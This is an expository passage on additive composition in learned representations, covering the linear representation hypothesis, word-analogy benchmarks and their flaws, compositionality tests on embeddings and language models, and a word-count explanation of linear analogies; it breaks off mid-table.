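# When Goals and Task Concepts Add Linearly in Learned Representations

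## What it means for concepts to add

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, a picture or an instruction, into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the input's representation. Researchers call this vector an embedding when it stands for a word, an image or a text, and an activation when they read it from inside a running network. In additive composition, the vector for a combination of concepts is the sum of a common baseline and a vector for each concept. The representation of a red square would equal the baseline plus a vector for "red" and a vector for "square", and changing red to blue would mean subtracting the "red" vector and adding the "blue" one. Interest in the idea grew after 2013, when researchers found that some word embeddings support sums such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Much current work on reading and controlling language models assumes some form of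 additive composition.

Applying this arithmetic to goals is attractive because it could replace training. If goals were vectors, a developer could add a goal to a model that lacks it, subtract an unwanted one, or combine two that no training run had paired. *Geometry of Values* (2026) describes starting with a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to prefer stance A to stance B, and producing a model with the opposite preference without training for it. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, flips the sign of the difference and adds it to the original weights. Flipping the whole difference changes too much, because the difference also includes what the model learned about following instructions. The method therefore has to isolate the preference part first, which requires a pair of models fine-tuned on opposing preferences. This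 assumes that the difference is a sum of separable parts.

### Vectors, directions and angles

Two numbers fix a point on a page, and three fix a point in a room. Representations in a large language model are vectors with thousands of entries, but the geometry is the same. One can picture a vector as a point or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Adding two vectors entry by entry is equivalent to starting the second arrow at the tip of the first. Subtracting P from Q gives the arrow from P to Q.

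The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and sums the results, so (1, 2)·(3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. If the dot product is zero, the vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. A vector's direction is the way it points, regardless of its length.

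A concept vector is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. They usually compute it by subtracting the average representation of inputs without the concept from the average representation of inputs with it. A linear probe is also a vector, but researchers use it to detect whether a concept is present, by taking its dot product with a representation and comparing the result with a threshold.

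### Shape and colour

The smallest case in which addition can fail has two concepts with two values each. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use shape and colour. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Show the network many inputs of each kind, average the representations within each kind, and four vectors result. Whatever the network, one can write them as

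r(s, c) = m + s·a + c·b + sc·d

There are four averages and four unknown vectors, so the decomposition always exists and is unique. The baseline m is the mean of all four averages. The vector a represents the part of shape's effect that is the same in both colours, and b represents the part of colour's effect that is the same for both shapes. The vector d is the interaction term, the part that no sum of a shape vector and a colour vector accounts for. It equals the red-square average plus the blue-circle average, minus the other two averages, all divided by four. Shape and colour add exactly when d is zero.

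Now put in numbers. Set m to zero, let a and b each have length 1 and d length 0.5, and let all three be orthogonal:

| | red (c = +1) | blue (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| square (s = +1) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, −1, −0.5) |
| circle (s = −1) | (−1, 1, −0.5) | (−1, −1, 0.5) |

Among red objects, the step from circle to square is 2a + 2d, or (2, 0, 1). Among blue objects it is 2a − 2d, or (2, 0, −1). Parallelism is the cosine similarity between these two steps, that is, between the vectors for the same change of concept in two different contexts. (Yang and colleagues call it abstraction, a term from neuroscience.) The dot product is 3 and each step has length √5, about 2.24, so parallelism is 3/5 = 0.6. Whenever a and d are orthogonal, the general formula is

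parallelism = (|a|² − |d|²) / (|a|² + |d|²)

A parallelism of 0.6 still allows a large prediction error. Suppose nobody has ever shown the network a red square, and someone tries to predict its representation from the other three. If the concepts added, the four points would form a parallelogram, and the red square would be at blue square plus red circle minus blue circle. That sum is (1, 1, −1.5), but the true corner is (1, 1, 0.5). The prediction misses by 4d, a length of 2, when the sides of the figure are only about 2.24 long. From the formula above, the miss as a fraction of the shape step is √(2(1 − parallelism)). At a parallelism of 0.9 the miss is still 45 per cent of the step, and it falls to 20 per cent only at 0.98.

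A probe can still read shape without error from the first entry, which is +1 for both squares and −1 for both circles. Applied to the mistaken prediction (1, 1, −1.5), this probe correctly returns "square", and a colour probe on the second entry correctly returns "red". Neither result shows that the point lies far from every real red square. A later layer that uses the third entry to group red squares with blue circles would put the predicted point in the wrong group.

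### Four claims in one phrase

When someone writes that a network represents a concept linearly, the phrase may cover any of four claims:

1. Some linear rule reads the concept from the representation.
2. Changing the concept moves representations in the same direction in every context.
3. Adding the concept's vector to a representation changes what the model does in the intended way.
4. Adding several concept vectors at once has the joint effect that their separate effects would predict.

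Readability is the weakest of these, and it holds in the example however large d becomes. If |d| is raised to 2, parallelism falls to −0.6 and the shape steps among red and blue objects point in largely opposite directions, yet the first entry still gives the shape every time. But a probe built from the red shape step alone, now (2, 0, 4), does not transfer. It sorts every red object correctly and every blue object wrongly. Yang and colleagues derive the general relation for noisy data. When a probe built on red objects is centred on the blue objects and applied to them, its error is roughly Φ(−L·p/2σ), where L is the length of the blue shape step, p the parallelism, σ the spread of the blue scores along the probe, and Φ the cumulative normal curve. With the original numbers and a spread of 0.5, the error is about 9 per cent, compared with a little over 1 per cent if steps of the same length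 had been parallel.

Concepts can also add perfectly without being linearly separable. Let d be zero, so that addition is perfect, and let b equal 2a. The four points then lie on one line at −3, −1, 1 and 3, in the order blue circle, blue square, red circle, red square. Shape alternates along the line, so no single threshold separates squares from circles. Networks face this kind of crowding because they have many more concepts to represent than dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activation is a sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a dot product recovers each feature. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough, but if the decoding must be linear, the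 requirement grows roughly with the square of k. A nonlinear algorithm may therefore recover features from a sum when no linear probe can.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish a concept change that always has the same direction from one that is always the same vector, with the same length as well. Only the second amounts to additive composition. In the running example, the two coincide because a and d are orthogonal. If d is 0.5a instead, the shape step is 3a among red objects and a among blue ones. Parallelism is then 1, but the fourth corner of the parallelogram is still off by 2a.

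Whether a direction holds across contexts also depends on how different the contexts are. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 vision models on ten concept changes, such as two to three, or clean to dirty. Within a single kind of image, such as handwritten digits, they found a direction more consistent than chance in 99.1 per cent of 2,530 tests. Between kinds of image, such as digits and raised fingers, they found one in 52.2 per cent of 13,984 tests. Directions can pass this test even when they are only weakly aligned. In CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, the change from two to three passed for every pairing of dots, fingers, digits and spheres, with cosines between 0.08 and 0.29. The cosines within each kind ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, which is a fairer ceiling than 1 because no two photographs differ in number alone.

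Whether adding a vector changes behaviour depends on the rest of the network. If later layers give the first entry no weight, an outside observer can still read shape perfectly, but adding (2, 0, 0) doesn't change the output. Even when later layers do use a concept, the best vector for reading it may not be the best one to add. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose the network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). The cat probe must give zero for happy, so it is (1, −1), and the happy probe is (0, 1). Adding the cat vector raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. Adding the cat probe raises the cat reading by 2 and lowers the happy reading by 1. Adding a feature's vector leaves the other readings unchanged only if that vector is orthogonal to the other features' probes, whatever the angle between the feature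 vectors.

Joint addition can fail even when each vector works alone. From the blue circle, the shape vector measured among blue objects, (2, 0, −1), leads exactly to the blue square, and the colour vector measured among circles, (0, 2, −1), leads exactly to the red circle. Adding both vectors to the blue circle gives (1, 1, −1.5), the mistaken prediction from before. Averaging each vector over both contexts gives (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which together reach the red square but individually miss their targets by a distance of 1. However, computing these averages requires the red square, so they cannot predict an unseen combination.

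People who combine steering vectors (vectors added to activations at run time to change what a model does) know that the vectors interfere with each other. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tunes a layer and a strength for each trait separately and compares four ways to combine traits. One of them removes from the second vector the component it shares with the first. This corrects for overlap, which is a different problem from interaction. Applied to the two vectors above, it reduces the miss from 2 to about 1.84, but it also lowers the shape entry from 1 to 0.6.

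### Strong, weak and causal versions

This family of ideas is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Its popular wording comes from a 2022 paper on toy models by researchers at Anthropic, who described features as directions in activation space. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some are. He judged the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. He later wrote that he should have been more confident and put "is wrong" in the title, referring to the strong version combined with the assumption that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. He remained sceptical of the strong version without that assumption as well.

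Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. This is a counterexample to the strong version, "one feature, one direction", but whether it matters for addition depends on the definition of linearity. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the 2022 wording had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the second idea was much deeper. It means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature makes it more intense. A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions, so the counterexample leaves open whether "Tuesday" adds to "meeting".

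The causal version is the most precise. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as a factor that can be changed in isolation. For example, changing "king" to "queen" changes the gender but keeps the language English. Two concepts are causally separable when every combination of their values makes sense, which is true of gender and language but not of "English to French" and "English to Russian". The hypothesis has three forms. In the subspace form, all pairs that differ only in the concept have parallel differences. In the measurement form, a linear probe gives the concept's probability. In the intervention form, adding a vector changes the concept and leaves causally separable concepts alone. The differences must lie in a cone, meaning that they are positive multiples of one vector. If the gender difference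 pointed the opposite way for royalty, it would still lie on the same line, but adding one vector would not make the same gender change for every pair.

Their theorems connect these forms at the last layer of a language model, where the model has one vector λ for the context and one vector γ for each possible next word. The word's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ). Differences between word vectors, such as queen minus king, are used to measure concepts, and differences between context vectors are used to intervene on them. The two kinds of vector are in different spaces, but they are linked by the same condition as in the cat and happy example, which is that a concept's steering vector has a zero dot product with the measuring vector of every concept separable from it.

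Stretching all the word vectors along some axis and shrinking the context vectors to compensate changes the cosines between vectors but leaves every output probability the same, so training does not favour one scaling over another. In the shape-and-colour example, stretching the third axis fourfold lowers parallelism from 0.6 to −0.6, but it does not change whether d is zero or affect the readability of shape. Park and colleagues address this by choosing the geometry in which causally separable concepts are orthogonal, which they estimate from the spread of the word vectors over the vocabulary. In that geometry, a concept's measuring vector and its steering vector coincide.

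Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise the worry in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A steering vector and a probe are lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform by different rules under a change of coordinates, so matching one to the other requires choosing a geometry. They conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one may not support another. The freedom to change coordinates varies across the model. The query and key vectors inside an attention layer, which determine how much one position in the text draws on another, can undergo any invertible change of coordinates as long as the change to one compensates for the change to the other. The cosine between two queries therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Most steering work is done in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer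 adds its output, and this particular freedom does not apply there.

### What a testable claim has to state

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 612 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They doubt that most of these papers have an actual hypothesis. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, that all features are represented linearly. The weak version, which most of the literature relies on, claims this only of some features, so its defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. The causal version is testable, but its theorems cover only the last layer, and experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The orthogonality that Park and colleagues report is also weaker evidence than it looks, since random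 vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

The survey's remedy is to state the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. Its best illustration is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which looked like evidence for a non-linear code. When the feature was redefined as "my piece" or "your piece", probes on the same network and games reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers.

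Lee and colleagues also require researchers to state whether a claim is about formation or use. A representation of a feature has formed if some linear map from the chosen layer predicts the feature on the chosen data with an error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if a stated intervention on it produces the matching change in output. Probes can show that a representation has formed, but only interventions can show that the model uses it. Much of the literature cites evidence for one to support conclusions about the other.

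This scheme is necessary for addition but too lenient. The survey counts a concept as formed if it can be read out, and the shape-and-colour network passes that test at any size of d. The two faultless vectors at the blue circle would pass a test of use that takes one concept at a time. A claim that concepts or goals add must also specify a held-out combination, which is a pairing of familiar concepts that was not used to compute the vectors and on which their sum can be wrong.

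## Word analogies and what their benchmarks measured

A word analogy tests whether adding and subtracting word vectors can predict a held-out word. A program receives three words, such as "man", "woman" and "king", and has to find the fourth from their vectors. For several years, scores on these questions were a standard way to rank word embeddings, and king − man + woman ≈ queen is still the usual illustration of the idea that meanings add. Much of the apparent success depended on a rule restricting which answers the program could give, and on how close the vectors of related words already were before any arithmetic.

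### The offset method

Write the analogy as a : a′ :: b : b′, for example man : woman :: king : queen. (Here a and b stand for words and their vectors, not for the shape and colour vectors used earlier.) The method has three steps:

1. Subtract a from a′. The result, woman − man, is the offset of the first pair.
2. Add the offset to b, which gives the landing point b + a′ − a.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the landing point and every word in the vocabulary, and answer with the word that scores highest.

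The third step is necessary because the landing point almost never coincides with a word.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) introduced the method in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, a model that reads text one word at a time and predicts the next. Although the network was given no information about grammar, its best vectors correctly answered 39.6 per cent of 8,000 grammatical questions, such as see : saw :: return : ?. Guessing would succeed a small fraction of one per cent of the time. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on word counts, reached 16.5 per cent at best. Mikolov and his colleagues assumed that all pairs of words in a given relation are "related by the same constant offset", and took the results as support. Read literally, this assumption describes exact additive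 composition, with a parallelism of 1 and steps of equal length.

In the same year, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the models behind word2vec, a much faster way to learn word vectors by predicting words from their neighbours. It also introduced what became known as the Google analogy test set, which has 19,544 questions covering 14 relations. The best vectors, which had 1,000 dimensions and were trained on six billion words of news, reached 65.6 per cent accuracy. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using a single pair, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Synonyms of the right answer counted as mistakes, but scoring was more lenient in that the program discarded the three question words before looking for the nearest word, a step the paper mentions in a parenthesis.

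### Right answers without the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, investigated how much of this accuracy came from the offset. He used three word2vec embeddings of web text and Wikipedia, trained with two, five or ten neighbouring words on each side. Most of his detailed figures come from the embedding trained with five.

When Linzen allowed the question words as answers, the word nearest to the landing point was b in 93 per cent of cases and a′ in 5 per cent, leaving at most 2 per cent for the right answer. A typical result has the form man : woman :: king : king. When he excluded the question words, the same embedding scored 60 per cent. People who solve analogies also rule out the question words, as he acknowledges, but a score obtained with that rule is weaker evidence about the geometry of the space.

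He then kept the exclusion rule and replaced the offset with something simpler. One baseline ignores the first pair and answers with the nearest neighbour of b. On plurals, such as banana : bananas :: car : ?, it was right 70 per cent of the time. Another baseline moves from b in the direction opposite to the offset, and it was still right 45 per cent of the time. A noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour, so a high score on plurals is poor evidence for a shared singular-to-plural direction.

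The offset did help. The full method beat the baselines in all 14 relations, and beat the nearest-neighbour rule by an average of 36 points. The baselines did badly on superlatives, such as great : greatest, so success there is better evidence that the offset helps.

Linzen's other check was to reverse the questions. The question debugging : debug :: screaming : ? uses the same offset as debug : debugging :: scream : ?, with the sign flipped, so a constant offset should do equally well in both directions. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 69 to 17 per cent for US cities and their states. No constant offset can exist for that relation, because if adding the same offset to every city's vector gave its state's vector, all the cities in a state would have the same vector. The reversed question is also ambiguous, since a state has many cities but only one counts as correct.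 But accuracy also fell, from 90 to 53 per cent, on the set of common capitals, where each country has one answer. Across relations, the change in accuracy on reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which doesn't use the offset at all.

Ranking embeddings by raw accuracy could also put the wrong one first. The embedding with a two-word window had the lowest accuracy, 53 per cent, but the largest advantage over the nearest-neighbour rule, 42 points. The embedding with a ten-word window scored 58 per cent, but its advantage was only 33 points.

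Averages over the Google set also hide how unevenly its questions are spread across relations. By Linzen's counts, about a quarter of the questions concern capital cities, and less than 3 per cent concern gender, the relation in the famous example.

### Harder relations and more distant words

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced benchmark, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations, ten of each of four types, with 50 word pairs per relation. The types are inflection (follow : followed), derivation (home : homeless), encyclopedic knowledge (cat : kitten) and lexicographic relations such as synonyms and opposites (sofa : couch). GloVe, a popular embedding from 2014, scored about 75 per cent on the Google set but under 30 per cent on BATS.

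Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, traced much of the difference in accuracy between relations to the distance between b and b′. On the 98,000 BATS questions, the further apart the two words lay in GloVe, the less often the method found b′, and the same held for word2vec. Accuracy was about 59 per cent for inflection, 26 per cent for encyclopedic relations and 8 per cent for derivation. Two forms of the same verb occur in similar sentences and end up close together, whereas "govern" and "government" do not. An analogy score therefore depends on whether the embedding places the words of the tested relations near each other. No embedding could do this for every relation, because a word takes part in hundreds of them.

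Distance doesn't explain all the failures. Rogers and colleagues fixed the second pair as marry : remarry and used different verbs and their "re-" forms as the first pair. Of the ten examples they list, only apply : reapply led to "remarry". The others led to "marries", "marrying", "eloped", "betrothed" or "fiancée". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" is the same in all ten, so the offsets must differ. The margins were often tiny. For example, with invest : reinvest, "marries" had a cosine of 0.59 with the landing point and "remarry" had 0.57.

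The word vectors often contained the relevant information even when the offset method missed it. Rogers and colleagues also trained a classifier on the class of possible answers, such as words for women, and then looked for a word that was both close to "king" and in that class. This method did considerably better than the offset method, and it did no worse when the question words were allowed as answers. Here again, a property can be readable even when addition fails, since a classifier can detect that "queen" is female although no single vector, added to male words, reliably gives their female counterparts.

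### Doctors, nurses and the exclusion rule

In some analogy questions, the correct answer is already one of the words in the question. The answer to snow : white :: sugar : ? is "white", but the program is not allowed to repeat a word from the question. This rule lowers BATS scores by a few points on colours and languages. It caused a bigger problem in research on social bias, where researchers used analogies such as man : computer programmer :: woman : homemaker as evidence that embeddings absorb sexism from text.

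If an embedding treated men and women alike, the answer to that question would be "computer programmer", which the rule forbids. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed the rule and repeated the best-known examples on word2vec vectors of Google News. The answer changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer", and for he : doctor :: she : ?, it changed from "nurse" to "doctor". Removing the rule also lowered accuracy on the Google test set from 74 to 21 per cent. The drop was smaller than in Linzen's embedding, but the cause was similar. The program usually repeated a word from the question, most often the second, as in man : king :: woman : king.

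The vocabulary cutoff and the direction of the query also affected results. One alternative method looks for a word whose offset from "doctor" is parallel to the offset from "man" to "woman". It returned "midwife" when the vocabulary was limited to the 50,000 most frequent words and "gynecologist" without that limit, because "gynecologist" ranks 51,839th. Nissim and colleagues also found that the first version of a 2019 paper had reported black : criminal :: Caucasian : police from a query run in the wrong direction. "Police" was among the answers to Caucasian : criminal :: black : ?, which is the opposite of the bias the paper reported.

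Getting "doctor" back does not show that the vectors are unbiased either, because without the exclusion rule the method tends to repeat one of the question words whatever the question is. Nissim and colleagues do not dispute that embeddings encode human biases, but they argue that analogies are the wrong tool for finding them.

### Separating direction from closeness

These criticisms left open whether the vectors lack regular directions or the test merely measures them badly. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, set out to separate the two. Call the two offsets p = a′ − a and q = b′ − b. Apart from a normalising factor, the score of the right answer is the dot product of the landing point with b′, which splits into three terms:

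(b + p)·b′ = b·b′ + p·b + p·q

The first term is the similarity between b and b′. The second does not involve b′. Only the third measures whether the two offsets point the same way. On BATS with word2vec, the first term was large and the third was positive but almost always smaller.

The same algebra explains why b is usually returned when it is allowed as an answer. For word vectors of length 1, the right answer scores higher than b only if p·q is greater than 1 − b·b′. The squared length of q is 2(1 − b·b′), so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.295 for inflection, the most regular of the four types.

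Offsets this far from parallel predict badly. By the formula for a missing corner of a parallelogram, a parallelism of 0.295 puts the predicted point 1.19 step lengths from b′, while b itself is only 1 step length away. Averaging reduces the error because the parts that vary from pair to pair partly cancel, but most of the error remains. If all offsets in a relation had equal length and this cosine with one another, the mean of ten would miss by 0.88 of a step and the mean of very many by 0.84. The ten-point gain that Mikolov and colleagues got from averaging is consistent with this.

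Fournier and colleagues also found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, correcting Rogers and colleagues' suggestion that the offset is too short to carry b to another word. Adding the offset leads far from b, but not towards any particular word.

Country names occupy one region of the space and capital cities another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even for a wrong pair such as France and London. A positive cosine between offsets therefore does not establish a relation such as "capital of". To address this, Fournier and colleagues used two measures. Offset concentration is the mean cosine between the offsets of a relation. Pairing consistency compares these cosines with those from shuffled pairs. To make the shuffled pairs, the researchers kept the first words of the relation and permuted the second words so that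 no true pair remained. The score is the probability that a cosine drawn from the true pairs is higher than one drawn from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 if every cosine from the true pairs is higher than every cosine from the shuffled pairs.

| Relation type (word2vec) | Standard test accuracy | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
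|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 69% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 16% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 20% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflectional relations clearly pass the test. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling the pairs lowered the concentration only from 0.198 to 0.170, and matching the first words of one relation with the second words of another even raised it to 0.260. The shared direction in these relations therefore mostly reflects the difference between two classes of words, and only slightly the link between specific pairs such as France and Paris. This is a risk for any concept vector built from averages, because the difference between two group averages always captures the gap between the groups, whether or not moving along it takes an individual member to its own counterpart.

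Judged by pairing consistency, the standard test also ranked embeddings wrongly. Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge as well as text, scored below word2vec on all four types of relation, with 36 per cent on inflection. Its pairing consistency was higher than word2vec's on all four, at 0.924 for inflection and 0.674 for encyclopedic relations.

Fournier and colleagues concluded that researchers should abandon the arithmetic test, but that the embeddings do contain linguistic regularities. Fournier and Dunbar (2021) described those regularities as weak in a follow-up, *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. The offsets are closer to orthogonal than to parallel, but more parallel than expected by chance. Fournier and Dunbar also pointed out that a theory of why embeddings pass the analogy test may explain the wrong thing, since the direction of the offsets contributes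 little to passing it.

### Analogies inside a language model

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, while a language model computes a new one at every layer and in every context. The language model's vector has to encode more than the word's meaning. Predicting the text that follows "boat", for example, may require its spelling, whether it is singular or plural, and which words it rhymes with. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether this additional information obscures the parallelogram in Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from 2023.

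They built their tool from attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Feucht and Bau's group had earlier found that some heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its exact written form. Each head has a matrix that determines what it takes from an activation and adds to the residual stream. The researchers summed these matrices over the top 80 meaning-copying heads to get a "concept lens", and over the top 80 form-copying heads to get a "token lens". They then put each word at the end of a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and took the activation at the last position. They multiplied this activation by a lens and applied the ordinary offset method.

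With raw activations, sums such as Athens − Greece + China gave the right capital 47 per cent of the time. The concept lens raised this to 80 per cent, about as good as the model's own answers after five worked examples. Feucht and colleagues report that the token lens raised accuracy from around 30 to around 80 per cent on changes of form such as code : coding :: dance : dancing. Analogies using plural nouns worked with either lens, but those using plural verbs worked only with the token lens, perhaps because the -s on a verb marks agreement and adds nothing to its meaning.

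A lens is a linear map, so it preserves exact additivity and can reduce an interaction term only by shrinking the directions in which that term lies. The improvement suggests that much of what disrupts the analogies in Llama lies in directions these heads largely filter out. Accuracy did not fall when each lens kept only the strongest 256 of its 4,096 dimensions. The researchers did not tune the lenses to analogies, since they had selected the heads for copying text.

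The result is not directly comparable with those from 2013. Feucht and colleagues' program chose only among the words in the task, whereas Mikolov's searched a vocabulary of up to a million. On the other hand, many of the wrong answers were question words, so Feucht and colleagues seem to have allowed those as answers. They did not measure pairing consistency, so some of the 80 per cent could come from an offset that points towards capital cities in general, with Beijing then chosen because it is close to China.

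They expected the relation "opposite" to fail, as it should if the relation is symmetrical. If adding a vector o leads from "up" to "down" and adding it again leads back, then 2o = 0, so o must be zero. But the pairs in their test all run from a plain word to a negated one, such as from "likely" to "unlikely", so this argument does not rule out a consistent "un-" vector.

### Predicting whole combinations

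Two studies from 2025 dropped the analogy format and tried to predict the embedding of a combination from its parts. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, used 2,458 sentences from a collection of task-oriented dialogues, each labeled with the concepts in it. A request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark, for instance, has the labels "genre", "theater name" and "location". There were 47 concepts in 90 combinations, and the researchers averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination. They left out one combination at a time, fitted one vector per concept to the other 89, and added the vectors for the missing combination's concepts to predict its embedding. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels 100 times.

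| Embedding | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Right answer in nearest five, true labels | Right answer in nearest five, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

These combinations were held out, and the sums beat the baseline by a wide margin. But the baseline is weak. Shuffling destroys the link between concepts and embeddings, so beating it shows that each concept has some consistent effect of its own, but not that the interaction terms are small. For SBERT, a model designed to produce sentence embeddings, the average cosine of 0.776 corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees between the predicted and actual embeddings.

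The study's results from different stages of training are a further reason for caution. In a BERT model (an earlier transformer from Google) with random weights, the additive prediction reached a cosine of 0.988, but shuffled labels did just as well because all the sentences had nearly the same embedding. The right combination was among the nearest five 44 per cent of the time before any training and 48 per cent after two million steps. Requests for the same things share many words, and even a random network's output depends on its input words. Shared vocabulary may therefore account for much of the retrieval score.

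Guo and colleagues also report that additivity in SBERT rises through the layers and drops at the last one, where the cosine falls from 0.941 to 0.776. The shuffled baseline falls further, from 0.827 to 0.487, so the advantage of the true labels grows from 0.11 to 0.29. Retrieval hardly changes, falling from 62 to 59 per cent. For word2vec, they split 278 words into a root and suffixes, such as weight + y + ly for "weightily". The sums beat the shuffled baseline, but their cosine with the true vectors averaged only 0.44.

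Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, ran an even simpler test that required no fitting. They compared the embedding of each of 8,956 English compound words, such as "bookstore", with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. The average cosine was 0.852 for Google's embedding model, 0.854 for Mistral's and 0.609 for OpenAI's. Ridge regression, which learns linear weights for the parts, raised these to 0.922, 0.914 and 0.767. A small neural network, which could in principle have captured interactions between the parts, did no better.

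Under plain addition, BERT had a higher cosine (0.891) than any of the other three, but unrelated compounds in BERT are almost as similar to each other. Nagar and colleagues therefore measured how much the distribution of cosines for the sums differed from that for random pairs of compounds, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). BERT scored 0.289, and the other three each scored above 0.81.

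A compound's embedding can have a high cosine with the sum of its parts just by being close to each part, without any direction being shared across compounds. If a compound has a cosine of 0.7 with each part, and the parts have a cosine of 0.4 with each other, its cosine with their sum is already 0.84. Nagar and colleagues also embedded all combinations of 25 adjectives and 25 nouns, which would have allowed a stricter test of whether the step from "ball" to "red ball" is parallel to the step from "cup" to "red cup". They mainly used these embeddings to compare the sum with paraphrases. For Google and Mistral, the embedding of "red ball" was closest to that of "red-colored ball", then to the sum of "red" and "ball", and then to longer paraphrases such as "color of ball is red".

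Nagar and colleagues also tested 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". In Mistral's embedding, sums predicted these slightly better than real compounds, with an average cosine of 0.862 against 0.854. They infer that additivity comes from the models' architecture and not from their training. The result doesn't support this, since a trained model can apply what it has learned to new words. Invented compounds also lack idiomatic meanings, like that of "hotdog", that could make them differ from the sum of their parts, and the model may simply process "zoodough" as "zoo" followed by "dough". Separating the effects of architecture and training would require testing a copy of the same network with random weights, as Guo and colleagues did with BERT.

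## Why training can make concepts add

Word2vec and language models are trained to predict words, not to make concepts add, yet some of their offsets are more parallel than chance would produce. Researchers have looked for the cause in the statistics of text, the training procedure, the geometry of the training data, and the need to handle new combinations. Each theory predicts exact or nearly exact addition under idealised conditions, so how well it explains real networks depends on how closely real data meet those conditions.

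### From word counts to sums

Let P(i) be the frequency of word i in a text, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j occur near each other. The ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) is 1 when the two words occur together as often as they would by chance. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour of others. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that, in the usual version of word2vec, the dot product of i's word vector with j's neighbour vector approximates the PMI of i and j, shifted by a constant. Regularities in the PMI values therefore tend to reappear in the vectors.

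Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose a simple source for such a regularity. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as male and royal, and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. The ratio for two words is then a product with one factor per attribute. In the simplest version of the model, the factor is 1 + s when the two words share the attribute and 1 − s when they differ, where s is the attribute's strength. Suppose s is 0.5 for gender and 0.8 for royalty. With "prince" as the neighbour, the values are:

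| Word | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 | 0.99 |
| queen | 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 | −0.11 |
| man | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | −1.20 |
| woman | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | −2.30 |

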